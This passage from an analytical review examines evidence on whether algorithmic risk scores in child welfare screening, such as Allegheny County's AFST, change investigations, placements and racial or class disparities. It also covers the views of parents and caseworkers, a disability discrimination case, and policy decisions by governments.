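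Part of the problem was that the trial randomised teams by day, so a family could be in the group without scores on its first referral and the group with scores on its next. If each referral had an even chance of going to a team with scores, a family whose first referral went to a team without them would have a 75% chance of getting a team with scores at least once in its next two referrals. A removal a year later would then be weak evidence of the first decision's effect. Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each household in one group.

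The pandemic further weakened the Douglas County trial, which ended in early 2020, because the follow-up period for the last families included the first lockdowns. The trial couldn't detect changes in removals overall, let alone whether those changes differed by race, so it supports neither the critics nor the supporters of these tools.

### Morning teams with scores, afternoon teams without

Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large western county, which introduced a score for its screening teams in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the county's case system, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. If the morning and afternoon referrals had been similar, this would have worked much like a randomised trial.

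Haim and Vaithianathan's data cover about 130,000 records of referred children from October 2020 to September 2023. Black children made up 17%, a much larger share than in the Colorado trial of 4,681 children. But they use race only to adjust their other results and report no effects by race. Race is also missing for 44% of the records. Callers first identify a child's race, and workers confirm it with families who have open cases, so race is more likely to be known for children with longer agency histories. These children also tend to have higher scores, so a comparison by race would leave out many low-scoring children, the group in which Grimon and Mills found their effect.

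Haim and Vaithianathan report small effects. When the score was available, teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the screened-in cases to an alternative response instead of a formal investigation. These effects faded after the first months, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Workers may have learned what they could from the score, or they may have stopped taking it seriously.

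The study's design is weaker than it first appears. Its stated method compares the gap between morning and afternoon teams before and after the tool arrived, but unreliable timestamps meant the sessions couldn't be told apart before December 2021. Afterwards, teams screened in 48% of morning referrals and 37% of afternoon ones. Without the earlier rates, we can't tell whether the score caused any of this difference or morning teams had always investigated more. The two sessions also received different kinds of referrals. For example, afternoon teams discussed more calls from medical staff.

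The main regressions use only 6,845 records and compare decisions teams made using the score with those they made without it. The table combines the published coefficients from the version with the most controls. Each figure is the percentage-point change when a team used the score.

| Risk category | Screened in | Formal investigation | Alternative response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | +6.2 | −8.0 |
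| Low | −9.1 | −1.4 | −7.7 |
| Medium | −8.6 | +5.6 | −14.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +5.7 | −9.9 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.2 |

These figures support the claim that teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals, but not the claim that families moved to the gentler track. Alternative responses became less common in every category, and formal investigations became more common in most. For very low-risk families, using the score was associated with a more intrusive response.

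In the first set of regressions, very high-risk referrals were 8 points less likely than very low-risk ones to get a formal investigation when teams did not use the score. In a second set, based on about 22,800 records and on whether the score was available, they were 13 points more likely to get one when the score was unavailable. Estimates that vary this much with the choice of records are poor evidence for any particular effect.

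Teams also chose when to look at the score, so comparing removals with and without it can't show cause and effect. Children were removed within two years after 2.1% of referrals in which teams used the score and 1.7% of the others, but the difference was not significant. The difference within 75 days was significant, at 0.36% against 0.13%, but those rates represent about 16 children in one group and 10 in the other. Teams may have been more likely to consult the score when a referral worried them. The referrals handled without the score also include all those from afternoon sessions, which had a lower screening rate for reasons that may be unrelated to the tool.

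The study's most credible comparison is between families with almost the same estimated risk whose scores appear on the screen in different colors because they fall on either side of a risk category boundary. Most of these boundaries made no difference. At the boundary between "high" (orange) and "very high" (red), families just above the line were more likely to be investigated, and more likely to get a formal investigation, than those just below it. At the boundary between "very low" and "low", families just above the line were unexpectedly less likely to be investigated. Staff may have treated red as an informal recommendation, even though the county gave no such instruction. If that effect is real, it would fall mostly on the groups with more scores in the red range.

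### When investigators' supervisors see the score

Effects on placement are hard to detect in hotline experiments, partly because so few referrals end in removal. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) tested scores at a later stage, in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors of investigations there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some supervisors' case records came with a risk score.

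Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. This is the best evidence so far that a risk score can change who enters foster care. Later maltreatment referrals fell, which suggests that some of the extra intervention protected children, but they may also have fallen because children in foster care spend less time in the homes that were reported.

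Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The smaller the change their trial could have detected, the more reassuring this finding is. Suppose a fifth of the children were Black, 5% of all children entered care and half of each group had a score. The margin of error for a change in the racial gap would be about three percentage points in either direction, and allowing for siblings would widen it.

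A plausible effect could easily be smaller than that. The AFST's race-free model would have flagged about 33% of Black children and 19% of others. If Northampton's scores were similarly distributed, and seeing a high score raised placements by five points for every flagged child, the racial gap in placement would widen by

(0.33 − 0.19) × 5 = 0.7 points

The trial would probably not detect a change of this size, even though it would be more than half as large as the unwarranted placement gap in Michigan. The change could also go in the other direction, because supervisors might respond to high scores more strongly for white children. Allegheny's results after investigation suggest that some workers did this. To learn which happened, an agency would need to pool several trials of the same kind and record race before anyone decides whether to investigate.

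## How workers read, follow and override the scores

Workers can override a score, as supervisors in Allegheny County regularly do. A tool's effect on racial gaps therefore depends partly on which of its recommendations workers reject, and for which children.

Suppose a score suggests investigating a share h of the children in a group. Workers reject a share a of those suggestions, and they investigate a share b of the children whom the score suggests leaving alone. They then investigate this share of the group:

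h(1 − a) + (1 − h)b = b + h(1 − a − b)

If workers reject a share a of recommendations to investigate and a share b of recommendations not to, and both shares are the same for two groups, the gap in investigations equals the gap in recommendations to investigate multiplied by (1 − a − b). For example, if a score flags 70% of Black children and 50% of white children for investigation, the gap in recommendations is 20 points. If workers reject 30% of each kind of recommendation for both groups, they investigate 58% of Black children and 50% of white children, a gap of 8 points.

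The gap in this example shrinks without workers correcting any bias. The score flags more Black children for investigation, so workers have more of those flags to reject. Deciding every case by coin toss would close the gap completely. If workers rejected flags more often for white children than for Black children, the gap could stay at 20 points or widen. A smaller final gap is therefore weak evidence that workers recognize a score's faults, unless they also reject its flags at different rates for different groups.

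### If the Allegheny score had decided alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied Allegheny's screening decisions from January 2015 to May 2018. They asked what would have happened if the first version of the AFST had made the decisions alone, investigating every child in a referral that scored 15 or more and closing the rest. The tool's display changed to "high risk" at 15, and that cut-off would have produced about as many investigations as the county carried out.

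Following the score alone, with a cut-off of 15, would have meant investigating 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. Workers who could see the score investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 20. The workers' gap was also smaller at every other cut-off from 10 to 20, though 15 gives nearly the worst result for the score.

The published counts also show how often workers disagreed with the score for each group. The two middle rows below follow from those counts.

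| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Referral scored 15 or more | 71% | 51% |
| Of these, workers screened out | 31% | 35% |
| Of the rest, workers screened in | 45% | 40% |
| Screened in overall | 62% | 53% |

When the child was Black rather than white, workers rejected suggestions to investigate slightly less often and investigated low- and medium-scoring cases slightly more often. If they had applied the same average rejection rates to both groups, about 33% and 42%, the gap would have been 5 points rather than 9. So the gap narrowed because workers often disagreed with the score, not because their disagreements favored Black families.

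That doesn't show that workers were biased against Black families either, because they may have been responding to Black children's higher scores. Among children in the high range, 52% of Black children and 44% of white children had scores that triggered the mandatory screen-in, which only a supervisor could override. Black children below the cut-off were also more often in the medium range than in the low range.

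### How workers explained their decisions

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Most described weighing the whole referral. One screener had a report about a mother of four with an alleged drug problem, a recent truancy case and children with bad teeth. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because of the combination of problems. Another wanted to close a referral that scored 20 because the child was already in custody and a home investigation would achieve nothing.

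Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public agencies and too low if they didn't. One pointed out that better-off parents "go to private therapists", whose records the county doesn't have. Five screeners also took into account racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they paid no attention to race, and that any effect on the racial gap was accidental.

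These accounts plausibly explain particular decisions, but they don't explain the smaller gap well. If workers had mainly been discounting inflated scores for Black families, we would expect them to have rejected more suggestions to investigate Black children, unless the higher scores hid that pattern. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions, and the researchers showed workers charts of the racial gaps before asking about them.

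Cheng and colleagues estimated that workers using their discretion made the right decision for 46.5% of children, while following the score alone would have been right for 51.0%. They counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or referred again within two months, and a closed referral as correct if neither happened. But workers told the researchers that they were judging immediate safety, such as whether there was food in the fridge, and not the chance of removal within two years. An investigation can also change what happens next, so the comparison with following the score alone is uncertain.

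### Why the two comparisons don't conflict

Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the AFST as a complement to human judgement in an office that makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. The 20-point gap is therefore what would result if the tool decided alone, a policy the county never adopted, and doesn't measure the tool's actual effect on families.

The county also sent the researchers updated data in April 2022. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the first paper and found that the main results held. GroupLens (2022), a University of Minnesota research group, published the new figures and a figure for the period before the tool, taken from the county's 2019 evaluation.

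| Black–white gap in screening | Original data | Updated data |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without the score | 11.3 points | 9 points |
| Score alone | 20 points | 18 points |
| Workers with the score | 9 points | 7 points |

The first row compares workers' decisions before and after the tool arrived, and shows that the gap fell by about 2 points. In the second row, the gap in workers' decisions is 11 points smaller than the gap in the tool's scores. Only the first comparison bears on whether adopting the tool made decisions more equal, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell whether the tool caused the fall.

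The score-alone figures still matter because the county's defaults move some decisions closer to the result of using the score alone. But supervisors overrode the default for 21% of the children whom the first version marked for mandatory investigation, screening them out.

### When the scores on the screen were wrong

For more than a year after August 2016, some of the scores that screeners saw were wrong. The software looked up each family's records while the screener waited, and it sometimes retrieved a zero instead of the correct value. An adult's role in the case could also change after the screener ran the tool. Most of the wrong scores were too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could open the correct records themselves.

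De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether people follow a machine when its output is wrong. A longer study with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compared 12,680 referrals from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from its first 17 months. The data included the score the tool should have produced for every referral and, for the later ones, also the score the screener saw.

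Screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced. They investigated 77% of the referrals that should have had a mandatory flag, up from 65% before. Among the other referrals, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. There was no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

Screeners didn't always follow the displayed score. Among referrals with the same true score, they were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score was too low than those whose displayed score was correct. Those investigations also led more often to services or a reopened case. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that screeners identified at-risk children whom the faulty scores made look safe.

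Screeners didn't know that some scores were wrong, but they had heard the caller and could read the family's history, and they seem to have given both more weight than the score. The errors also weren't random. The software could wrongly replace information with a zero only if the family had something in its records, so the underscored families may have been in more danger than others with the same true score.

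The evidence of the opposite error is weaker. The fault wrongly put a mandatory flag on 41 referrals. Screeners investigated these more often than similar referrals without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. With so few referrals this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if a default leads to investigations that would not otherwise have happened.

Screeners investigated about the same share of the highest-risk referrals whether or not the high-risk protocol's mandatory flag appeared. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap narrowed most among the highest scores, which suggested that the protocol had helped. But if the flag made little difference to screeners' decisions, something else may have caused much of the narrowing, such as closer attention to family history. The comparison is imperfect because most referrals that lost their flag still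 showed a fairly high score.

### Racial and class gaps in the same referrals

Fogliato and colleagues also compared referrals by race and by neighborhood. They counted a neighborhood as poor if at least 20% of its households were below the poverty line. The last column shows what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of referrals but chosen those with the highest displayed scores.

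| Share of referrals screened in | Before the tool | Workers with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poor neighborhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighborhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. The margin of error on the change is at least 2.5 points in either direction, so the data would also fit a fall of 2 points, and the result does not necessarily conflict with the studies that found a fall. This study also found no sign that screeners followed the score more closely for one racial group than for another, which is consistent with the rejection rates above.

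The class results are more interesting because there is little other evidence on class. The score alone would have produced an 11-point gap between poor and other neighborhoods. Workers produced a 5-point gap before they saw the score and a 1-point gap afterwards.

Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the tool didn't affect this gap, because none of the relevant terms in their regression was statistically significant. But the regression splits the change into a general shift, a shift that grows with the score and a shift for flagged referrals, and it tests each part separately. Added together, the estimates imply a narrowing for a correctly scored referral with a 15:

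−0.020 − (0.012 × 15) = −0.20

That change is in log-odds, and is about 5 percentage points when screeners investigate around 60% of referrals. The published results don't include a margin of error for the combined change.

The class gap in screening may well have narrowed, so "no effect" is too strong a conclusion to draw from these numbers. As with other findings from Allegheny, the cause of any change is uncertain because the county changed its field-screen rules in the same month. Neighborhood poverty is also only a rough measure of whether a family is poor.

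### Team discussions in Douglas County

Eiermann, Wildeman and two coauthors used transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after the county introduced its tool. Unlike records of decisions, transcripts can show what people say to each other when a score appears. The teams discussed 207 referrals, for about 12 minutes each. In the meetings where they had access to the tool, they were supposed to open it only after forming an initial view.

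When the score matched a team's view, the workers said so and moved on without questioning it. Scores near the middle of the range frustrated them, because they had to choose between investigating and closing the referral. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the predicted chance of placement, which could have helped, but the teams talked only about the score.

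When a score contradicted the team's view, the discussion ran longer and was mostly about what was wrong with the score. Workers said the tool gave too much weight to old history, or to one factor such as a parent's drinking, and used no information about the current allegation or the family's present circumstances. In one case they closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

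Suppose the team had been discussing the hungry seven-year-old and had decided to investigate. A score of 3 could mean that the family was in little danger, or only that it had never come to the agency's attention. The Douglas County workers would probably have chosen the second explanation and kept their decision. That may be sensible for one family, but if workers doubt scores only when they disagree with them, the scores can't help them correct many of their mistakes.

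Eiermann and colleagues found two decisions that changed because of a score, one with a score of 16 and the other with a score of 20. Both times, the team had planned to close the referral but decided to investigate instead. If this pattern held generally, scores would lead to more investigations of high-scoring families but no fewer of low-scoring ones, and groups with more high scores would see most of the increase.

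In the larger Colorado trial, by contrast, teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children when they could see the score. Timing may be one reason. Those teams opened the tool before their main discussion, and Grimon and Mills think it changed what they paid attention to. In Douglas County, people had mostly made up their minds by the time they saw the score.

The researchers also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions, but this is weak evidence that the scores had no effect. The estimate was −0.02 per point with a standard error of 0.04, so a score ten points higher could correspond to anything from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of investigation. The study doesn't compare families by race, and workers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts are better evidence of how people argue about a score than of how often it affects a decision.

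### Guessing how the tool works

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny's screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises the findings in its research review. The screeners didn't know which records the AFST used or how much each one counted, and they had their own theories about it. Some ran the tool again with slightly different information to see whether the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it.

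Workers used the details of an allegation to build an account of what was happening in the family, then relied on the score or overruled it depending on how well it fitted that account. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or didn't want to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback.

The county takes these findings as a sign that workers use the tool prudently. The findings do suggest that screeners think about the score, but screeners can do that without knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Two screeners may treat the same family with the same score differently if only one believes that public benefits inflate scores. The county has said that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got, so a screener who always discounts scores for families on benefits will sometimes discount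 the wrong ones.

### If lawyers and judges saw the scores

Allegheny does not show the score to investigators or courts. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) tested what might happen if they saw it. About 250 people, mostly lawyers with experience of child welfare or juvenile cases, read two accounts of possible neglect adapted from real Texas disputes. They rated on a six-point scale how likely they would be to order the child into state custody, then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score and gave a new rating.

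People who saw a high score moved further towards custody than people who saw a low one, by about 0.6 points for a 10-year-old boy and 0.8 for a 5-year-old. A medium score raised support for custody by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with a low one. People's first answer was still the best predictor of their second, and their confidence hardly changed.

The direction of the effect is convincing because participants were randomly assigned the scores they saw. Its size in a real court is much less certain. Only 10 of the participants were judges, and no one heard evidence or saw a family. Participants were all told that the model was 90% accurate, which is more than developers can claim for the tools in use. They were also asked for a new answer "given" the score, which invites people to change their minds. The experiment didn't vary the child's race, so it can't show whether lawyers would respond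 to the same score differently for Black and white children.

The county's practice of keeping scores out of court seems to have some value. Trail argues that it may not last, because lawyers have a duty to ask for relevant evidence and agencies have no obvious legal reason to withhold a score. If a judge saw a score, its racial and class disparities could directly affect placement decisions, which hotline scores now affect only indirectly.

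### Consistent with what?

One of Allegheny's stated aims for the AFST is greater consistency. Screening decisions became more closely related to the score on average after 2016, but two screeners might still make different decisions about the same family.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) uses referrals from December 2016 to December 2019 to compare screeners who had done the job before the tool was introduced with those who had not. The experienced screeners were far more likely to investigate, even when the displayed score and the other recorded features of the referral were the same. Newer screeners followed the score more closely. A family's chance of being investigated therefore still depended on who handled the referral. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that this difference varied with the child's race.

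Staff turnover could reduce the inconsistency, as people who learned the job without a score leave and people who follow it more closely replace them. But the formula at the start of this section implies that the racial gap would then move towards the score's own gap. Suppose Allegheny's workers had rejected the score's suggestions half as often as they did, and equally often for both races. The gap in screening would have been

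20 × (1 − 0.16 − 0.21) ≈ 12.6 points

which is wider than the 11.3 points before the tool existed. That figure uses the first version's scores and a cut-off of 15, so it isn't a forecast for the current tool. It does show that the claim about consistency and the claim about fairness need separate evidence, because workers could agree with the score, and with each other, more often while their decisions became more racially unequal.

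## What families report and what governments have decided

Parents in Allegheny County can't see the score that the AFST gives their family, and neither can their lawyers, so parents usually can't tell whether the score affected what happened to them. They do know what an investigation does to a family and whether they trust the agency that scores them. Several governments have dropped predictive tools over fairness concerns like theirs, while the US government has begun paying states to build more of them.

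### Parents and caseworkers in seven workshops

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven video workshops with 35 people. Fourteen described themselves as parents affected by the system, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work. The groups overlapped because a parents' organisation that helped with recruitment also trains parents as advocates. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how risk models work, and then participants talked for an hour and proposed changes.

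Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Their answers hardly changed between the start and end of the workshops, so the presentation probably didn't create these opinions.

Parents mostly feared more surveillance and intervention. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child. She expected that risk scores would leave parents fighting a computer system as well as an agency. Caseworkers feared that managers would blame them if they overrode a high score and a child then died.

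The caseworkers' fear matters for racial gaps. In the calculation for Allegheny's first version, workers who rejected 33% of suggestions to investigate and 42% of suggestions not to, for both races, would have produced a gap of 5 points. If fear of blame cut the first figure to 20%, the gap would be

20 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.42) = 7.6 points

A former foster youth who now runs a private agency argued that six open cases on a family's record show six times the system failed to help. Several participants wanted to apply the models to the system instead, to rate agencies and foster homes or to advise teachers when not to call the hotline. In the case of the hungry seven-year-old, such a tool might refer the teacher to a local service that could help with food. The idea of advising teachers is interesting because much of the Black–white gap arises when people decide whom to report, and a hotline score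 is calculated only after that decision.

Participants also wanted developers to leave out zip codes and demographics. Gillis and colleagues' work suggests that leaving out race can sometimes make decisions more unequal, and Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' request conflicts with such research. But one parent objected to being judged by what her neighbors had done, and a smaller average gap between groups wouldn't address her objection.

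Not everyone opposed the tools. An official who licenses services thought they could remove some subjective bias while larger reforms were under way. Two child welfare staff wanted to abolish the agencies but keep the tools, and one parent wanted the reverse.

The survey numbers don't show what parents in general think, because participants were recruited through personal contacts and one parents' organisation, and people with strong complaints are more likely to volunteer. Because the workshops weren't tied to any county with a tool, much of what participants said about scores was prediction, though they spoke about investigations from experience. Only one participant had been a foster youth, so nearly everyone whom removal is supposed to protect was left out. Stapleton and colleagues side openly with affected families and conclude that agencies should not use these models at all.

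Brown and colleagues (2019) had already run workshops in partnership with an agency that was developing a model. They asked workers and community members about particular design choices, not whether the agency should have a model. According to Stapleton and colleagues, these participants were also uncomfortable with the algorithm because they distrusted the existing system. Brown and colleagues recommended more transparency and better communication. The distrust appeared both with and without an agency's involvement, so it probably wasn't caused by who ran the workshops.

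### What the Associated Press found

The Associated Press reported the Carnegie Mellon findings on Allegheny's scores to a national audience in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The county replied that the researchers had described a "hypothetical scenario", since its workers can always override the tool.

The county also gave reporters an unpublished analysis by the tool's developers, which found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations. Two of those developers later co-authored the 2026 study that estimated a fall of 3.3 points. The two analyses may have covered different years or used different methods, but the earlier result is another reason to treat the 3.3-point estimate as uncertain.

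The report's figures from Los Angeles County look more alarming than they are. In the city of Lancaster, Black children make up 22% of the child population but were the subject of nearly half of the investigations that the county's model flagged in its first months. Suppose that the agency already investigated Black children at twice the rate of others. They would then make up

(0.22 × 2) / (0.22 × 2 + 0.78) ≈ 36%

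of investigations. If the model flagged 15% of those and 9% of the rest, as the county's audit implies, Black children would make up about 48% of flags. On these assumptions, roughly half of the difference between 22% and 48% would exist before the model scored anyone.

Court records in these cases are sealed, so the reporters could not identify any family the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation and relied instead on people who work with such families. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, said clients had asked whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance, and she couldn't tell them. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster child who became a therapist and placement specialist in the county, said officials had dismissed her questions about why the agency had investigated particular families.

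Frank also disputes the county's account of its main safeguard. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says no investigator or caseworker ever sees a score. Frank says she heard a social worker discuss a mother's score in court in about 2018, in a case that ended in foster care. She says in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that a caseworker told two of her clients that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk.

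Both stories come from one lawyer, and the county told reporters it could not imagine how a score would end up in court. Biddle's account fits the county's better than the lawyer's, because she could see the original report and the screening decision but never the tool. The dispute matters for placement because a score that reached caseworkers or judges could directly affect removals. A log of who opened each score would help settle the dispute.

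Other counties planned to be more open. Larimer County, Colorado, told the Associated Press that it would share scores with families if it adopted its tool, because a manager there thought it unethical not to. Douglas County said it would share them on request. But more than a year later, an ACLU lawyer told the ABA Journal that the ACLU knew of no agency that gave parents or their lawyers the score.

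### The Hackneys and the Justice Department

Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their baby to a Pittsburgh hospital in October 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. Doctors treated her for dehydration and malnutrition, and in November the county placed her in foster care. Both parents have disabilities that affect their memory or understanding. They suspected that the AFST had singled them out, but the county would not tell them their score, according to the Associated Press' *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*.

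Frank filed a federal civil rights complaint for the family in October 2022. The Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that lawyers in the Justice Department's civil rights division had cited the AP's earlier reporting when urging people to submit complaints. Frank told the ABA Journal that the department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and it doesn't appear to have announced a result since or said whether the investigation has ended.

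The inquiry arose from concern that the AFST has at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, as well as Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities. The county defends using this information by saying that it predicts the outcome, which is removal. But disability could predict removal because workers and judges remove disabled parents' children more readily. Traci LaLiberte, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates.

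It is also unsettled whether risk models can legally use information related to parents' disabilities. Robyn Powell, a law professor, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids governments to use screening criteria that point to people with disabilities. Emily Putnam-Hornstein replies that every child welfare risk tool she knows of, on paper or computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. Common use doesn't make the practice lawful. The issue overlaps with class, since many parents with disabilities also rely on public benefits.

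The family sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors on February 29, 2024, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) sets out their allegations and doesn't mention the AFST. According to the hotline referral, both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities. A nurse allegedly told the caseworker she wouldn't send the baby home with the family because "they all seem to have disabilities". A supervisor then mentioned the parents' disabilities in the application for emergency custody.

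If these allegations are true, people raised the parents' disabilities at three points in the case without relying on a score. A malnourished baby would probably have led to an investigation anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence that the tool caused a removal, and it looks more like an example of the human bias that supporters want a score to correct. But a model that counts disability as a risk is unlikely to correct that bias.

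### Would a fair score be enough?

Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar, argues that child welfare agencies mainly police Black and poor families and that the help they offer disguises this. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks examines the Allegheny tool and makes a related argument about class, based on the tool's reliance on public-service records. On this view, a score could treat every racial group equally and still extend surveillance of families who are already watched too much.

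Whether risk models increase surveillance depends on what "surveillance" means. The evidence on hotline tools is mostly against the claim that they lead to more investigations. Investigation rates fell slightly in Allegheny after the tool arrived, and in the larger Colorado trial they were about the same with and without scores. The Northampton trial gives more support to the claim that these tools increase surveillance, because scores there led to more placements among the highest-risk children.

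If disparity means unequal exposure to investigators, the critics have a strong point. Suppose people refer 100 of every 1,000 Black children and 50 of every 1,000 white children to a hotline. If screeners investigate 62% of the referred Black children and 53% of the referred white children, as Allegheny's did with the first version of the tool, they investigate 62 of every 1,000 Black children and about 27 of every 1,000 white children.

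| Investigated, per 1,000 children | Black | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening at 62% and 53% | 62 | 26.5 | 2.3 |
| Screening at 53% for both | 53 | 26.5 | 2.0 |

Even if screening were perfectly equal, Black children would still be twice as likely to be investigated, because they are reported more often. Whether that difference is unjust depends on how much of it reflects need, which researchers still dispute.

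Surveillance can also include the records kept on families, and counting investigations can't measure the harm those records do. Charity Chandler-Cole, who serves on a Los Angeles County commission for children, entered foster care as a teenager after she was arrested for shoplifting underwear for her sister. When she was an adult, social workers visited her after someone falsely reported that a grand piano, which the family didn't own, had been thrown at her nephew. She fears that an algorithm would count both events against her permanently.

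Parents in the workshops said that this kind of fear leads families to hide their problems. Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's human services department, opposes giving parents their scores partly because it might discourage them from seeking services. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether fewer parents used public drug treatment or mental health care after learning that the county used those records.

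Supporters reply that rejecting risk scores leaves existing bias in place. The Michigan studies did find bias in decisions workers made without scores. But that doesn't show that scores would reduce the bias, and the evidence from Allegheny on whether they do is uncertain.

The reply also treats the choice as one between a score and no change. Workshop participants suggested smaller caseloads, closer supervision of new workers, different reporting laws and money for families. There is decent evidence that extra income reduces maltreatment. Cancelling a model would not pay for much of it, though. Stapleton and colleagues put the payments to Allegheny's developers at more than $1 million. Spread over five years and about 15,000 screening decisions a year, that is

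$1,000,000 / (5 × 15,000) ≈ $13 per decision

Staff time and training would add to the figure, but probably not enough to change a family's circumstances. The stronger objection is that the tool could harm families, including in ways that averages would miss. As one participant pointed out, a model could narrow the overall racial gap while making things worse for some families, such as those with a long record and no current danger.

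### Why some governments stopped

New Zealand considered a model before Allegheny had one. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues built a prototype that used national data to predict whether the child welfare agency would confirm maltreatment by the time a child was five. The minister for social development opposed the plan, writing "These are children, not lab rats," and the government scrapped it after documents revealed the minister's opposition.

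Emily Keddell of Otago University raised a separate objection. She concluded that the model would probably have flagged more Māori families for investigation and added to their stigma. Vaithianathan answered that she had worked extensively with Māori researchers and that agencies should listen to critics and decide for themselves. Keddell's forecast is plausible because an agency decides whether maltreatment is confirmed, and its decisions may reflect its habits. But New Zealand never used the model, so nobody knows whether workers who saw the score would have treated Māori families more equally or less equally than workers who didn't.

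Illinois dropped Eckerd's open-case tool, and the Associated Press lists the state among the places where concerns about reliability and racial disparities ended plans for a model. Stapleton and colleagues say agencies abandoned many private companies' tools because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked.

California gave the clearest official reason for no longer exploring a predictive risk model. The state spent $195,273 on a two-year project with Putnam-Hornstein's team, during which it studied how a model might affect racial equity. A spokesman said, "These findings resulted in the state ceasing exploration." He didn't say what the findings were.

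Oregon's statewide hotline tool, introduced in 2018, included the child's race in its calculation and applied a "fairness correction" meant to reduce racial bias. The state dropped the tool in June 2022 over equity concerns, two months after the Associated Press published its investigation. The investigation's main racial figures described how Allegheny's model, which did not use race, scored children. Those figures were a good reason for Oregon to examine its own tool, but they couldn't show whether the correction worked or whether Oregon's decisions had become more unequal.

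Los Angeles County went ahead with a model whose developers left out criminal history and zip codes to address community concerns about racial bias. The same developers continued to use such data in the Pittsburgh area, which suggests that local politics, as well as accuracy, affects which data a model uses.

### Federal money for new models

Support for these tools in Washington is somewhat bipartisan. In 2022, President Biden's Department of Health and Human Services funded a study, co-authored by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, which concluded that Allegheny's approach could be a model for others. The Trump administration has gone further in supporting the tools.

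President Trump signed an executive order on foster care on November 13, 2025. *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), published in the Federal Register, requires the health secretary to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep foster caregivers, match them with children, and direct federal funds. It doesn't mention scoring families who have been reported. It also calls for a yearly scorecard that measures, among other things, how well states reduce unnecessary entries into foster care.

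The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees child welfare funding, has supported much wider use of predictive models. Its issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, published on March 5, 2026, recommends them for hotline screening and for supervising investigations. It argues that they are more accurate and consistent than the manual forms most agencies use. The brief also says that trials and quasi-experimental studies indicate the tools have the "potential" to reduce disparities.

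The evidence supports the word "potential" but no stronger claim. The trials were too small to settle whether risk scores narrow racial gaps, and part of the fall in Allegheny's removal gap probably has other causes.

On May 28, ACF (2026) offered $6 million for pilot projects, citing the executive order. It said predictive models could reduce unnecessary foster care entries by identifying low-risk families whom agencies can safely divert, while bringing children who need placement into care sooner. Those effects would change the number of placements in opposite directions, and the announcement includes no estimate of which would be larger.

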